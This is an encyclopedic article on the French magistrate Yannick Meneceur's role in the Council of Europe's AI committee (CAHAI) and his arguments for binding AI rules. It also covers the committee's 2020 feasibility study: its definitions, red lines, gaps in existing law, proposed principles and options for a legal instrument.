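# Yannick Meneceur and the Council of Europe's AI committee (CAHAI), 2019–2021

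## Meneceur's post in the committee's secretariat

Yannick Meneceur is a French magistrate who worked at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, while its member states were considering a treaty on artificial intelligence. They gave the question to a temporary body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which worked from 2019 to 2021. Meneceur was a policy adviser in its secretariat, the staff who prepare a committee's meetings and documents. In 2022 the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) succeeded CAHAI and went on to negotiate a convention. The main dispute throughout was whether AI needs binding international rules or recommendations and guidelines (soft law) would be enough.

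During these years, Meneceur argued for binding rules in articles and a book published under his own name. How far this justifies looking for his influence in the committee's papers depends a good deal on what his job was and when he held it.

Meneceur came to the post with experience in both law and court computing. In *Le parquet européen* (2021), an issue of Le nouveau pouvoir judiciaire, the magazine of a French union of judges and prosecutors, he wrote that he had been a court clerk, an analyst at the finance ministry, a deputy prosecutor working on cybercrime, and then manager of an IT project at the justice ministry. In 2014 he joined the secretariat of the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a Council of Europe body that compares national court systems and publishes an evaluation of them every two years. CEPEJ wanted a special adviser who could measure how information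 technology affected the efficiency and quality of courts, and his knowledge of databases and statistics counted in his favour. He wrote that the hard part was getting out of a purely French way of thinking, because courts in the member states differ so much in procedure and in how they organise their work.

In 2018 he moved to another department to work on a wider subject, the effect of digital technology on human rights and the rule of law. A speaker's biography for the Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2019* (2019) describes him as an adviser on digital transformation and artificial intelligence. He called himself a "digital sherpa", and in 2021 he said his work included supporting negotiations between governments (including the groundwork for a possible AI treaty), coordinating a network of experts, and explaining new technology to colleagues in conferences and webinars.

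### The Council of Europe and the European Union

Meneceur joked in the same article that the first challenge of the job was repeatedly telling people that he lived in Strasbourg, not Brussels. People often confuse the Council of Europe with the European Union, and the distinction matters here because both were working on AI rules in 2021.

The Council of Europe had 47 member states at the time. Its Information Society Department counted 28 of them as EU members, a figure from before the United Kingdom left. The others included Russia, Turkey and Switzerland, and all three sent delegates to CAHAI. The European Court of Human Rights belongs to the Council of Europe. The EU can pass regulations that apply directly in its member states, whereas the Council of Europe's binding instruments are treaties, which bind only the states that ratify them. States outside the organisation, including non-European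 ones, can also join its conventions.

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed an EU regulation on AI, which raised the worry that the EU and the Council of Europe were duplicating each other's work. Jan Kleijssen, the director responsible for the Council of Europe's information society work, addressed this at a CAHAI meeting on 27 May. According to the Council of Europe's *Rapport abrégé* (2021), he said that the EU text dealt with requirements for products and the market, while the Council of Europe wanted high-level provisions to prevent or reduce harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Kleijssen had an interest in defending his organisation's project, but his description of the EU text fits the proposal's legal basis, Article 114 of the EU's treaty, which concerns the internal market. The two organisations also followed each other's work closely, and a Commission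 official attended CAHAI meetings.

### How CAHAI divided its work

The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, adopted CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September 2019. Its members are the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies. They asked CAHAI to find out whether a legal framework for designing, developing and using AI was feasible and what it might contain, with the organisation's existing standards in its three fields (human rights, democracy and the rule of law) as the starting point. CAHAI was to study the question and make proposals, and negotiating a treaty would need a further decision by the ministers.

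All the member states could sit in the plenary, which first met on 18–20 November 2019. According to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019), the plenary elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia as chair, Peggy Valcke of Belgium as vice-chair, and five other members of a steering group, the Bureau, from Estonia, Italy, France, Switzerland and Germany. It told the Bureau to start by mapping the treaties and soft law that already applied to AI, as well as the technology's risks and opportunities, and told the secretariat to help. Other interested states could attend Bureau meetings without a vote and at their own expense.

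The delegates were mostly civil servants from ministries of justice, foreign affairs or the economy, with some ambassadors and a few professors. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2019) also includes officials from EU bodies, observers from the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the Holy See, and representatives of Microsoft and two telecoms associations. France sent three people, including Marine Kettani of the justice ministry, who won a seat on the Bureau. Meneceur, though a French magistrate, is listed with the Council of Europe's own staff and did not represent France.

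Three working groups did most of the detailed work:

- The Policy Development Group (CAHAI-PDG), under Wolfgang Teves of Germany and Zoltán Turbék of Hungary, prepared the feasibility study.
- The Consultations and Outreach Group (CAHAI-COG) was responsible for a public consultation of governments, companies, academics and civil society.
- The Legal Frameworks Group (CAHAI-LFG) began in February 2021 under Valcke and Riccardo Villa of Italy, and drafted possible treaty provisions.

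In October 2020, the secretariat told delegates that the policy group would give direction on substance and the legal group would then write the provisions, according to the Council of Europe's *Compte rendu* (2020). The legal group divided its work among seven sub-groups, including one on scope and definitions, one on legal liability, and one on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that states should prohibit or suspend because they are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

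### What the secretariat could and could not do

The secretariat's staff had no vote, but they produced a large share of the documents that the voting members received.

Some of the secretariat's work was routine, such as circulating templates for written contributions, collecting comments and keeping an inventory of the Council of Europe's existing work on AI. Writing the meeting reports was less routine, because the secretariat had to condense two days of disagreement into phrases like "some members" and "the Group agreed". In October 2020 it presented three chapters of the draft feasibility study to the policy group and reminded members that their role was to be as clear as possible about the legal form they preferred. In February 2021 it worked with the legal group's co-chairs on a suggested table of contents for the committee's final product. After the consultation closed, the secretariat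 analysed the 260 replies with help from the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac and his team.

Whoever chooses the headings and drafts the summary has some influence over what the next meeting discusses, but delegates could and did push back. When the secretariat presented the study's introduction in October 2020, some members objected that a first chapter should not already raise a legally binding answer. Others replied that only a list of options would be no use to the committee. The group also had the chapter on the Council of Europe's own AI work shortened.

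The secretariat's staff did not control the larger decisions. At its first meeting, described in the Council of Europe's *Liste des décisions et rapport abrégé* (2021), the legal group agreed to write provisions that could go into a binding treaty. It also noted that the choice of instrument was the Committee of Ministers' alone, and that the provisions could be adapted to soft law if the ministers preferred it. Andrey Neznamov, co-chair of the consultation group, said twice in June 2021 that the consultation analysis was not binding, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021). The legal group would decide which ideas to develop, and the ministers would decide what to do with the result.

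Any one adviser's contribution is also hard to identify, because the October 2020 minutes name the chairs and directors who spoke but attribute everything the committee's staff said to "the Secretariat". Meneceur worked below two co-secretaries, a head of department, a director and a director general, so many people could have worked on even a paragraph known to come from the secretariat.

His own account is the best evidence of his role in the drafting. In Le nouveau pouvoir judiciaire, he wrote that he had contributed directly to CEPEJ's ethical charter on the use of AI in courts. He was vaguer about CAHAI, listing its forthcoming texts among the legal instruments that his post gave him the chance to help create and draft. He therefore quite likely worked on CAHAI drafts, but his account does not identify any passage as his.

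### The participant lists, 2019–2021

Meneceur was in the secretariat from the start. He appears as "Policy Adviser", under the co-secretaries Clementina Barbaro and Livia Stoica Becht, on the lists for the first plenary in November 2019 and the policy group's meeting of 15–16 October 2020. Stoica Becht then moved to another post in the organisation. By the legal group's meeting of 10–11 February 2021, Kristian Bartholin had replaced her, and Meneceur was still "Policy Adviser".

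The Council of Europe's *Plenary Meetings* page lists two more plenaries in this period, both held by videoconference, on 6–8 July and 15–17 December 2020. Each fell between two meetings at which Meneceur had the same job, so there is no particular reason to suspect a break in his service.

He had a second title. The March 2021 magazine article gives his post as head of the Digital Development Unit, in the Information Society Department, and he signed himself the same way in *Are we ready for the digital era?* An organisation chart dated April 2021 (Council of Europe, 2021) lists two people under Digital Development, Meneceur and CAHAI's co-secretary, Barbaro. Most likely, "Policy Adviser" was his role on the committee and the unit was his place in the organisation.

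Meneceur is no longer on the list for the policy group's meeting of 27 May 2021. The co-secretaries are still Barbaro and Bartholin, but the adviser is Alexsandr Tiulkanov, "Special advisor on digital developments". The list for the consultation group's meeting of 22–23 June also includes Tiulkanov but not Meneceur.

Meneceur's regular part in CAHAI meetings probably ended between 11 February and 27 May 2021. He is missing from two lists in a row, and another adviser, Tiulkanov, was present both times. The lists sometimes mark absent officials as "apologised", but not Meneceur. One absence would be weaker evidence, because Laetitia Dimanche, a project assistant who had plainly not left, is on the February list, missing in May and back in June. However, Tiulkanov's title was different from Meneceur's, and neither report mentions a replacement. If the April chart was up to date, Meneceur was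 still in the unit for most of the time between those dates. He could also have stayed in the unit and stopped attending.

### Seconded, then on leave

The OECD's *Kristian Bartholin* profile lists Bartholin as head of the Digital Development Unit, which Meneceur had run, and as secretary of the new committee, CAI, from 2022. Two undated biographies give Meneceur other titles at the Council of Europe, but neither is enough to establish which job he took straight after CAHAI. The OECD's *Yannick Meneceur* profile lists him as "Programme Specialist, Digital Innovation and Transformation", and *Yannick Meneceur* on ActuIA, a French AI news site, lists him as a head of division.

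The biographies also seem to differ on his status. The OECD and SEEDIG's *Yannick Meneceur* (2020), a speaker's page for a regional internet governance forum, describe him as "seconded from the French judiciary", while ActuIA describes him as *en disponibilité*. Under French public service law, a seconded magistrate (*en détachement*) works for another employer but keeps building up promotion and pension rights in the judiciary. A magistrate *en disponibilité* is on a kind of unpaid leave, during which those rights generally stop growing.

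Both descriptions can be right, for different years. By his own account, Meneceur arrived in 2014 on loan (*mise à disposition*), an arrangement in which the home administration normally keeps paying the salary. He says he won a fixed-term contract through a recruitment competition in his second year and was on secondment from 2016, as he still was when he wrote the article published in March 2021. ActuIA's profile describes him as on leave and still at the Council of Europe, so it probably refers to a later period.

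A time limit on secondments may explain the timing. Another article in the same magazine issue gives five years as the maximum for a long secondment, and five years from 2016 runs out in 2021, the year he drops off the lists. But the limit cannot have been very strict, because a magistrate on secondment to the French railways writes later in the issue that her predecessor had stayed for more than six years. The change of status may have had nothing to do with his leaving CAHAI's meetings.

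A later biography from the Ordre des avocats au Conseil d'État et à la Cour de cassation, the bar of France's highest courts, places all his Council of Europe work under *disponibilité*, including the comparison of court systems that he began in 2014, but his own dated account is the better source on this point. The biography dates from September 2025 at the earliest, and by then he was back in France as an inspector of the justice system. The Université de Strasbourg also lists him as a part-time associate lecturer who is working on a doctoral thesis on the international and European regulation of AI.

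## Meneceur's published case for binding rules

Meneceur had already taken a side in print on the subject of that thesis. His book *L'intelligence artificielle en procès* ("Artificial intelligence on trial"), subtitled "a plea for international and European regulation" in translation, was published by Bruylant in May 2020, six months after CAHAI's first plenary. According to the Council of Europe's *Yannick Meneceur receives the Cercle Montesquieu 2021 Award* (2021), the book won a prize that an association of French legal directors gives each year for the best publications on business law or managing legal departments.

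Meneceur's shorter writings from 2018 to 2020 show how he reached that position. He held that machine learning is statistics, and that its results depend on choices made by whoever builds it. He did not trust the companies that build it to write their own rules, so he concluded that the rules had to come from public law, and from more than one country's law. He argued the first two points at length but came to the third more slowly, and in 2018 he was still defending soft law.

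### Machine learning as statistics

In his October 2018 article *Les systèmes judiciaires européens à l'épreuve du développement de l'intelligence artificielle*, Meneceur used "AI" to mean machine learning and set aside machines comparable to the human mind as pure speculation. Programmers wrote the rules for older expert systems by hand, whereas a machine-learning program looks for correlations in data that someone has selected for it. In his example, a program given past temperatures and sales can estimate how many ice creams a town will buy at 25 degrees. If one shop sells far more than the others, a person still has to work out whether the cause is the heat or the quality of the shop's ice cream.

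The same method can be applied to divorce judgments. The program receives the length of each marriage, the spouses' jobs, wealth, age and health, and the sum the judge awarded. For a new couple, it can estimate the chance of an award and a range of likely amounts. Meneceur thought this much less reliable than the ice cream case, because temperature and sales are physical measurements, while the correlations in a judgment are between pieces of language. Those correlations may have nothing to do with why the judge decided as he did.

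His main example was COMPAS, a program that courts in some American states use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A private company, Northpointe, built it around a 137-item questionnaire that does not ask about ethnicity. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica checked its scores for almost 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. By Meneceur's account, they found that 61 per cent of the predictions were right, that the program overstated the risk for black defendants, and that white defendants who reoffended had received a low-risk score twice as often as black defendants who reoffended. Northpointe replied that people with a high-risk score reoffended at the same rate whatever their ethnicity.

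Meneceur reported the computer scientist Krishna Gummadi's point that both findings can be true. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 40 reoffend, and 20 in the second, of whom 16 reoffend. Its flags are right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, and it misses a fifth of the reoffenders in both. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (20 per cent), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5 per cent). When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot make all three of these figures equal across them, so someone has to choose which inequality to accept.

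Meneceur thought that legislators and the courts should make this choice, rather than a private designer. This is the strongest part of his case, because someone would still have to make the choice even with a better program, unless its predictions were perfect.

His claims about what the technology could do have aged less well. In September 2020 he published an article on DataJust, a French justice ministry program meant to inform people about compensation for bodily injury by analysing court data. According to the summary in Rouvière's *L'intelligence artificielle au risque du mythe* (2020), Meneceur argued that AI works mostly in closed settings such as the game of Go and less well in an open one such as law, that users may stop checking its output against their own experience, and that a moratorium on AI in the justice system would be reasonable. Language models now handle legal text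 far better than anything available in 2020, so the comparison with Go now gives little support for a moratorium. The concern about users who stop checking is probably stronger now, because fluent answers are easier to trust.

Rouvière, a law professor at Aix-Marseille, objected instead that the sharpest critics were attacking projects, not realities, and that lawyers might be fighting a ghost. Even a simple search engine with AI, Rouvière wrote, took enormous effort and never gave a fully satisfactory result. This is a fair warning against legislating for systems that don't exist. But DataJust doesn't fit that warning well, because the government had already created the program by decree, and American courts were using COMPAS.

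Meneceur supported some uses of AI in the justice system but opposed letting it decide cases. Shortly before the book appeared, he told the blog of Avenue Code, a software consultancy, that using AI to make court decisions was "nonsense". Legal language has what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an "open texture", which leaves room for the parties to show that their case is new and for the judge to interpret. If a rule leaves no such room, he said, applying it is administrative processing and no longer justice. But he regretted that so little money went into using data science to study caseloads and staffing, which could help explain the large differences between European court systems. He also asked why only people who could pay should have AI-enhanced search of case law.

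Meneceur's premise that AI is a family of statistical techniques raises a harder problem, because it is not obvious why such a family should have a law of its own. Dumouchel (2023), in *AI and Regulations*, argues that people wrongly treat AI as something that exists in itself, when it is a set of technologies that can differ widely, and that this leads to inefficient regulation. Meneceur had seen the difficulty in 2018. He cited a remark by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft that engineering has no general ethics either, and concluded that the rules should combine foundations common to all machine learning with specific ones for the courts. His view of the technology therefore supports a short list of common rules and a good deal of sector law, but gives little support to a single detailed code for all AI.

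### Company ethics and public charters

By 2018 Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft were promoting "ethics by design". Meneceur asked whose ethics they meant, and wrote that any claim to self-regulation raises questions of legitimacy, relevance and effectiveness. He complained that some technology entrepreneurs behaved quite differently from how they talked, and that they treated their tools' output as a standard to follow when it was only a partial and slanted picture of reality. He thought very few experts were in a position to argue with them. In the Avenue Code interview he added that public decision-makers easily fall for commercial claims about complex technology.

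These complaints are about companies that write their own rules. They have much less force against a charter written by public authorities, and in 2018 Meneceur wanted one urgently. His article proposed six principles for machine learning applied to court decisions:

- Designers should try to neutralise discriminatory bias, or at least warn users about it.
- Judges should remain responsible for their decisions and never base one solely on a program's suggestion.
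- Nobody should use court data to build profiles that threaten people's privacy, dignity or safety.
- Designers should assess the effects on fundamental rights together with lawyers and social scientists.
- Training data should come from certified sources, and every later change should be traceable.
- Methods should be open to outside audit, and designers should publish error rates.

Two months later, on 3 December 2018, CEPEJ adopted the ethical charter on AI in justice that he had contributed to. The Council of Europe says all the member states made this decision in plenary.

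He also addressed the objection that charters are soft law and bind nobody. On this view, a state that relies on them has given up its role as guarantor of rights, and only treaties, constitutions and statutes will do. Meneceur agreed that binding texts would probably come, but thought softer ones could first serve as useful "laboratories" for separating what was essential from what was not. They could also draw everyone involved into a public debate and give legislators time, because political haste tended to produce digital laws of only secondary importance. This defence of soft law is still the best reply to his later plea for binding rules.

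The Université de Strasbourg's list of his publications shows the change of emphasis in their titles. A 2018 book chapter is about an "indispensable" European ethical charter. A May 2021 article is titled *Justice et intelligence artificielle : la confiance naîtra d'une réglementation internationale* (trust will come from international regulation). He had not necessarily contradicted himself, because a laboratory is supposed to produce results that someone then uses. But the book came only about a year and a half after the CEPEJ charter, which is a short time to test one. The Council of Europe had also moved towards a treaty in that time, and preparatory work for it had become part of his job.

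The 2018 principles do contain one good reason to go further, since several of them cannot work without legal force. An outside auditor cannot examine a company's program if the company refuses. Northpointe, as Meneceur noted, disputed ProPublica's findings without making its own method transparent, and a voluntary charter would not have changed that.

### Existing law and the case for a treaty

Someone who agrees that AI needs binding rules can still doubt that it needs new ones. Winston Maxwell of the engineering school Télécom Paris points out in *How can artificial intelligence be regulated?* (Caulier, 2021) that AI "is not outside the law", since data protection law and the rules for sectors such as health and finance apply to it.

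Meneceur's own texts give this reply a good deal of support. He based his 2018 principles on the rights to a fair trial, an effective remedy, private life and freedom from discrimination, all of which the European Convention on Human Rights already protects. When he told Avenue Code that courts needed "a binding and imperative legal framework" and not "a simple ethic", he meant that convention, which has been in force since 1953, rather than a future AI treaty.

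So the gap for new law to fill was narrower than the book's subtitle suggests. The European Convention binds states, and people generally invoke it after something has gone wrong. A defendant can hardly complain of a discriminatory score if neither he nor the judge can find out how the program produced it. The existing rules mostly lacked duties that apply earlier, such as testing for discrimination, documenting the data and letting auditors in. Maxwell's argument works well for a bank or a hospital, which already has a regulator with powers of inspection, but less well for a company selling risk scores to courts.

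Meneceur's shorter writings suggest two reasons why he wanted international law as well as European law. The first is that legal software crosses borders easily. His 2018 survey found Lex Machina, IBM's Watson and Luminance on sale in several European countries at once. The second is that the Council of Europe covers states that EU law does not reach, a point he made to Avenue Code while stressing that the Council's mandate was not economic. He also had a model in the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine. A footnote in the 2018 article mentions it, and people were already citing it as an example of how to proceed.

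A wider treaty is harder to conclude because more governments have to agree to it. Ifri (2025), a French institute of international relations, says that international AI rules are produced by many actors whose interests often diverge, and that they reflect current geopolitical tensions. It also considers the risks serious enough to make common rules urgent. In 2024, states agreed on a convention that the Council of Europe, on its *Artificial Intelligence* page, calls the first internationally binding legal text on the subject. Agreement was therefore possible, though states may have weakened the text to reach it.

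Another risk is regulating too early, which Meneceur himself had raised in 2018. Later events in the EU give this concern some weight. In May 2026, ActuIA reported on its *Ethics, Trust & Regulation* page that Europe was delaying its obligations for high-risk AI, including recruitment and other personnel tools, to December 2027. Such a delay can mean that legislators acted before anyone could comply, or only that companies wanted more time. Either way, it is a problem for detailed product rules. A treaty of general principles is less exposed to this problem, though it also gives an auditor less to check.

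Meneceur was right about the broad direction. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation around the world, finds that governments have moved from voluntary guidelines to binding rules at an unprecedented pace. It also warns that using the term "AI regulation" loosely gives the public a false sense of safety. That is a fair concern about any general call for regulation, because a binding text can still protect very little.

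### Joint work and institutional texts

In 2022 the journal *Réseaux* published an article co-written by Meneceur, whose English title is *Four shades of AI regulation*. Cairn, the platform that hosts the journal, lists among his co-authors Bilel Benbouzid of the Université Gustave Eiffel and Nathalie Smuha, the independent expert on CAHAI's feasibility study. The subtitle, "A cartography of normative and definitional conflicts", describes a map of disagreements about AI regulation, whereas the book is a plea. The Université de Strasbourg lists him as a contributing author of the article, but as the main author of a 2019 article on AI and court records. The four-part classification is therefore shared work and probably not a good guide to his personal opinion. The article also shows that he and Smuha worked together as scholars, but it is not evidence that he contributed to what she wrote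 for the committee.

Meneceur used a simpler division for the Council of Europe's own work. His chapter in *Un droit de l'intelligence artificielle*, a collective volume published around the start of 2023, separates the organisation's "horizontal" work, which covers AI in general and includes CAHAI and CAI, from its "vertical" work in specialised fields. Official Council of Europe talking points, written while CAHAI was at work, make the same division and cite the organisation's treaties on data protection (1981) and cybercrime (2001) as precedents. The division partly answers Dumouchel's objection, because a general treaty does not have to replace the rules for each field. But Meneceur was presenting the Council's programme, so his chapter is not independent support for it.

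Meneceur's opinions were his own, but they were not always clearly separate from the Council of Europe's, and he was hardly a dissenter within it. According to a footnote in the 2018 article, the analysis is personal and does not commit the Council of Europe. Yet when the book won its prize, the Council of Europe called the award "an important endorsement" of its own efforts to regulate digital technology. On 4 June 2020 a Strasbourg bookshop held a public discussion on how to regulate AI. According to ActuIA's *What regulation for artificial intelligence?*, the two guests were Meneceur, as the book's author, and Clementina Barbaro, as co-secretary of CAHAI. Meneceur's director, Kleijssen, held similar views and wrote in *Conseil de l'Europe et intelligence artificielle* of protecting human rights through binding rules backed by sanctions.

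### The later writings

Since leaving the Council of Europe's treaty work, Meneceur has written more about how lawyers use AI. His second book, *Intelligence artificielle générative et professionnels du droit* (November 2024), is about generative AI and the legal professions. In March 2025 he spoke at a legal publisher's conference, on a panel about how to strengthen trust in technologies such as AI in legal practice, according to Lamy Liaisons' *Forum des Éclaireurs du droit 2025* (2025). Four years earlier, he had proposed international regulation as the way to strengthen that trust.

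A 2025 article in *Les Cahiers de la Justice* is subtitled "Ambitions of an approximation industry", which suggests that he still thinks of AI as statistical estimation, as he did in 2018. None of these titles repeats his plea for a treaty or suggests that he has withdrawn it. By then the convention existed, and his courses at Strasbourg included one on the international and European regulation of AI and another on certification policies for AI systems.

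## The 2020 feasibility study and the choice of legal instrument

The convention grew out of a 56-page feasibility study that CAHAI adopted on 17 December 2020, the last day of an online plenary. More than 200 people took part, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). CAHAI concluded that existing law left gaps that voluntary rules alone could not fill, and that the right framework would probably combine a treaty with softer instruments. This cautious wording followed three months of discussion about how firmly the committee should commit itself.

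### How the committee wrote the study

Outside consultants had already done much of the groundwork. Catelijne Muller wrote a report on how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Alessandro Mantelero of the University of Turin reviewed the international instruments that already applied, mainly in data protection, health, democracy and justice. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 116 documents on AI ethics, most of them from Europe, North America and Asia.

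The policy group had to build on this work. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Policy Development Group* (2020) allowed member states to name up to 20 experts, and interested observers and participants could join them. The group first met on 21–22 September 2020 and divided most of the chapters among sub-groups, which had less than four weeks to produce a draft. By the October meeting the draft had reached version 0.3, and the group's chair, Wolfgang Teves, wanted it shorter and less repetitive. The full committee commented on a later version in November. The secretariat then compiled the comments paragraph by paragraph while the group prepared another draft for the plenary.

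Two independent experts advised on the draft's policy and substance: Nathalie Smuha, a researcher at KU Leuven who had coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI, and Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat spokesman in the House of Lords. The study cites two of Smuha's papers, one of them in support of an international agreement on red lines. Her advice may well have shaped that passage, though the citation doesn't prove that she wrote it.

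The secretariat, which then included Meneceur, presented chapters 1, 2 and 4 in October. According to the Council of Europe's September minutes, the group had asked the secretariat to draft chapter 4, on the organisation's own AI work, and the first version of chapter 2, on scope and definition. No individual drafter is named in the minutes. It is also unclear from them who wrote chapter 1, which the secretariat may have presented without having written it.

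Chapter 6 was supposed to report the results of the public consultation, but the consultation had not happened yet, so the chapter is a single paragraph about plans for 2021. The ministers had asked CAHAI to base its work on broad consultations, but it chose its general direction before holding the main one.

### A broad definition and a test of risk

Delegates disagreed in September about whether a treaty on AI had to define AI. One delegation thought a workable definition was impossible and pointed to the Oviedo Convention, which lays down principles for biomedicine without defining it. Another wanted at least a minimal definition. The group agreed to describe AI by its effects on people and institutions, regardless of the underlying technology.

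The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) covers both programs that learn from data and older ones that follow hand-written rules, whereas Meneceur had used "AI" in 2018 for machine learning alone. The broader scope is reasonable, because a family that loses its housing benefit to a faulty program is harmed just as much whether the program learned its rules from data or a programmer wrote them. A narrow technical definition could also go out of date quickly, while a very vague one would let each country apply the treaty differently.

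A broad definition is useful in a survey of risks but causes problems in a treaty, because a government has to know whether it covers ordinary payroll software. CAHAI accepted that later drafters might need to narrow the definition, and a few members wanted a clearer one.

CAHAI thought AI differed from other technologies in its scale, its opacity and its ability to learn from its own results. Scale matters because even a tiny error rate can harm many people. For example, a hypothetical program that gets 0.1 per cent of 5 million benefit decisions wrong makes 5,000 wrong decisions. CAHAI also wanted assessors to consider the risk of not using AI. If officials would have got 15,000 of those decisions wrong (0.3 per cent), the program would be an improvement. However, the program may make the same mistake about every applicant of a certain kind, whereas mistakes vary from one official to another.

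Opacity makes such mistakes hard to find, sometimes even for the developers, and the number of companies involved can make it hard to say who is responsible. Learning from past results can then make the problem worse. If a lending program wrongly rejects people from one district, there are no records of them repaying loans, so its next version has no evidence to correct the mistake.

Since these dangers depend on how people use a system, CAHAI recommended matching the rules to the risk of each application and exempting applications that pose none. Assessors would consider how severe, likely, widespread and reversible any harm might be. This approach suits a program with one job better than the general-purpose models that now do thousands. CAHAI partly foresaw this problem. It noted that many systems can move from one sector to another, and cited this as a reason for some safeguards that apply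 in every sector.

### Red lines: a list or a test

Chapter 7 of the October draft listed red lines, and some members objected to the list. According to the Council of Europe's English minutes, they wanted red lines to apply more generally to uses that breach human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and to depend on context. This is a strong argument, because whether a technique is dangerous depends on how it is used. Face recognition, for example, can unlock a phone or pick demonstrators out of a crowd. A fixed list would also miss techniques developed later.

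The police force or ministry that wants a system may also be the one that applies a test of context, and a list leaves it less room to justify using the system. An agreed list also helps with competition. As CAHAI pointed out, a state that bans something alone may worry about losing business to states that don't.

The group agreed to redraft the section, and the adopted study recommends that states consider a ban or moratorium where an application poses significant or unknown risks that existing law cannot adequately reduce. The examples that "might" qualify are remote biometric recognition that risks leading to mass surveillance or social scoring, and covert manipulation of individuals. Even then, a state could allow exceptional use if its law provided for it and the use was necessary and proportionate. The study did not itself prohibit any particular system and left that decision to the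 treaty's drafters.

### The gaps in existing law

Like Maxwell, CAHAI did not think that AI was operating in a legal vacuum, and Mantelero found that existing instruments gave an appropriate common basis. He still recommended a more specific binding one. The Council of Europe's study gives several reasons why the older texts might fall short:

- Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as sex or ethnicity. If a program finds that users of a certain web browser will pay more, a shop can charge them more, because a choice of browser is not a protected characteristic.
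- Convention 108+, the updated version of the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, limits decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An official who glances at the screen and clicks "approve" may be enough to take a decision outside that rule. The treaty also covers only personal data.
- The right to a fair trial is very general. Some judges might read into it a right to examine evidence that an AI system produced, and others might not.
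- A person whose own rights suffer can go to court, but it is much less clear who can sue over damage to an election or to public institutions.

National law had not filled these gaps either. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four told CAHAI that they had adopted legal frameworks for specific AI systems.

Ethics guidelines were not much of a substitute either. Ienca and Vayena found that the guidelines shared broad principles but differed sharply on what to do in practice. Transparency was the most common principle, yet it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening the training data to auditors or something else. Only just over half of the guidelines mentioned human rights.

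A few delegations thought existing treaties might be enough. In October, some members added that any regulation interferes with people's freedom, so the committee should say exactly where current standards fail. These objections had some merit, because the European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case specifically about AI and CAHAI knew of none pending, so nobody could show that its judges would fail to adapt the law. CAHAI replied that people cannot challenge discrimination they cannot see, and mentioned the low number of complaints to equality bodies. That number is weak evidence, since there would also be few complaints if there were little discrimination. The browser and "solely" examples are more persuasive, because they follow from the wording of the law and do not need a failed court case to prove them.

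### Nine principles and the duties they create

In chapter 7, CAHAI proposed nine principles to fill the gaps. It took them from Ienca and Vayena's report and its own discussions, so much of the proposed law came from voluntary codes. Each principle comes with rights for individuals and duties for states, which would have to impose requirements on the organisations that build and use AI. The table gives one or two examples of each.

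| Principle | Rights for individuals | Duties for states |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | To know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a person | Reserve for humans any task that would risk violating dignity if a machine did it |
| Prevention of harm | To life and to physical and mental integrity | Ensure that developers meet safety and security requirements, and that testing continues after launch |
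| Freedom and autonomy | To contest an AI decision and have a person review it | Require human oversight that fits the risk |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | To equal treatment, including where several grounds combine | Have systems that public bodies buy independently audited before use |
| Transparency and explainability | To learn promptly that AI made or informed an important decision, and to get a useful explanation | Require records of the data and methods behind risky systems |
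| Data protection and privacy | To respect for private life, including protection from AI profiling | Protect people against AI-driven mass surveillance |
| Accountability | To an effective remedy, against companies as well as public bodies | Make sure that public authorities can always audit private systems |
| Democracy | To free elections and diverse information | Act against the use of AI to interfere unlawfully in elections |
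| Rule of law | To examine and challenge AI-informed decisions in justice and policing | Keep judicial decisions under human oversight |

Several of these rights depend on transparency. Someone who doesn't know that a program was involved in a decision can hardly ask for a human review of it. CAHAI admitted that it isn't always possible to explain why a system produced a particular result, and in those cases it wanted independent auditors to be able to examine how developers had built and tested the system. It also allowed for trade secrets and national security, which could weaken the right to an explanation considerably. It was firmer on public purchasing, saying that authorities should not buy a system if the supplier insists on secrecy that prevents a human rights assessment or its publication.

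Members disagreed about human oversight in October. Some said human involvement was not always feasible or desirable, and some said citizens should not be scared of automated decisions. The adopted text adjusts oversight to the risk and requires that anyone who has to step in have the time and real power to overrule the system. This answers the objection fairly well and would also close the "solely" loophole.

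Chapter 9 covers ways to check compliance. CAHAI listed five tools: human rights impact assessments, certification, independent audits, continuous automated monitoring, and "sandboxes", in which a company tests a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. It wanted systems checked before launch and throughout their lives, because a system that keeps learning may behave differently after it has been tested. It also warned that companies might use certificates to shield themselves from liability.

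Each state, however, would decide which tools to make compulsory. One country could require yearly audits while its neighbour relied on voluntary labels, and both could claim to follow the treaty. CAHAI saw this risk and recommended cooperation between states, along with some form of international follow-up, such as a committee of the treaty's parties or an observatory, though it thought it was too early to choose which form.

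### The options for a legal instrument

CAHAI considered several legal forms for these principles. Amending existing treaties would require the fewest new institutions. An additional protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would be the strongest possible statement of commitment, and it would make new rights clear without people having to wait for a suitable case to reach the court. But it would be the wrong place for detailed technical duties, and it would add to the workload of an overloaded court that might lack the necessary expertise.

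Updating Convention 108+ would use the national data protection authorities, which already have staff and powers. The convention also contains several of the right principles. But it covers only personal data, and states had only finished revising it in 2018. Amending the cybercrime convention would have the same problem of scope. CAHAI also considered combining a human rights protocol for the principles with an updated data protection treaty for the details, but this would be slow.

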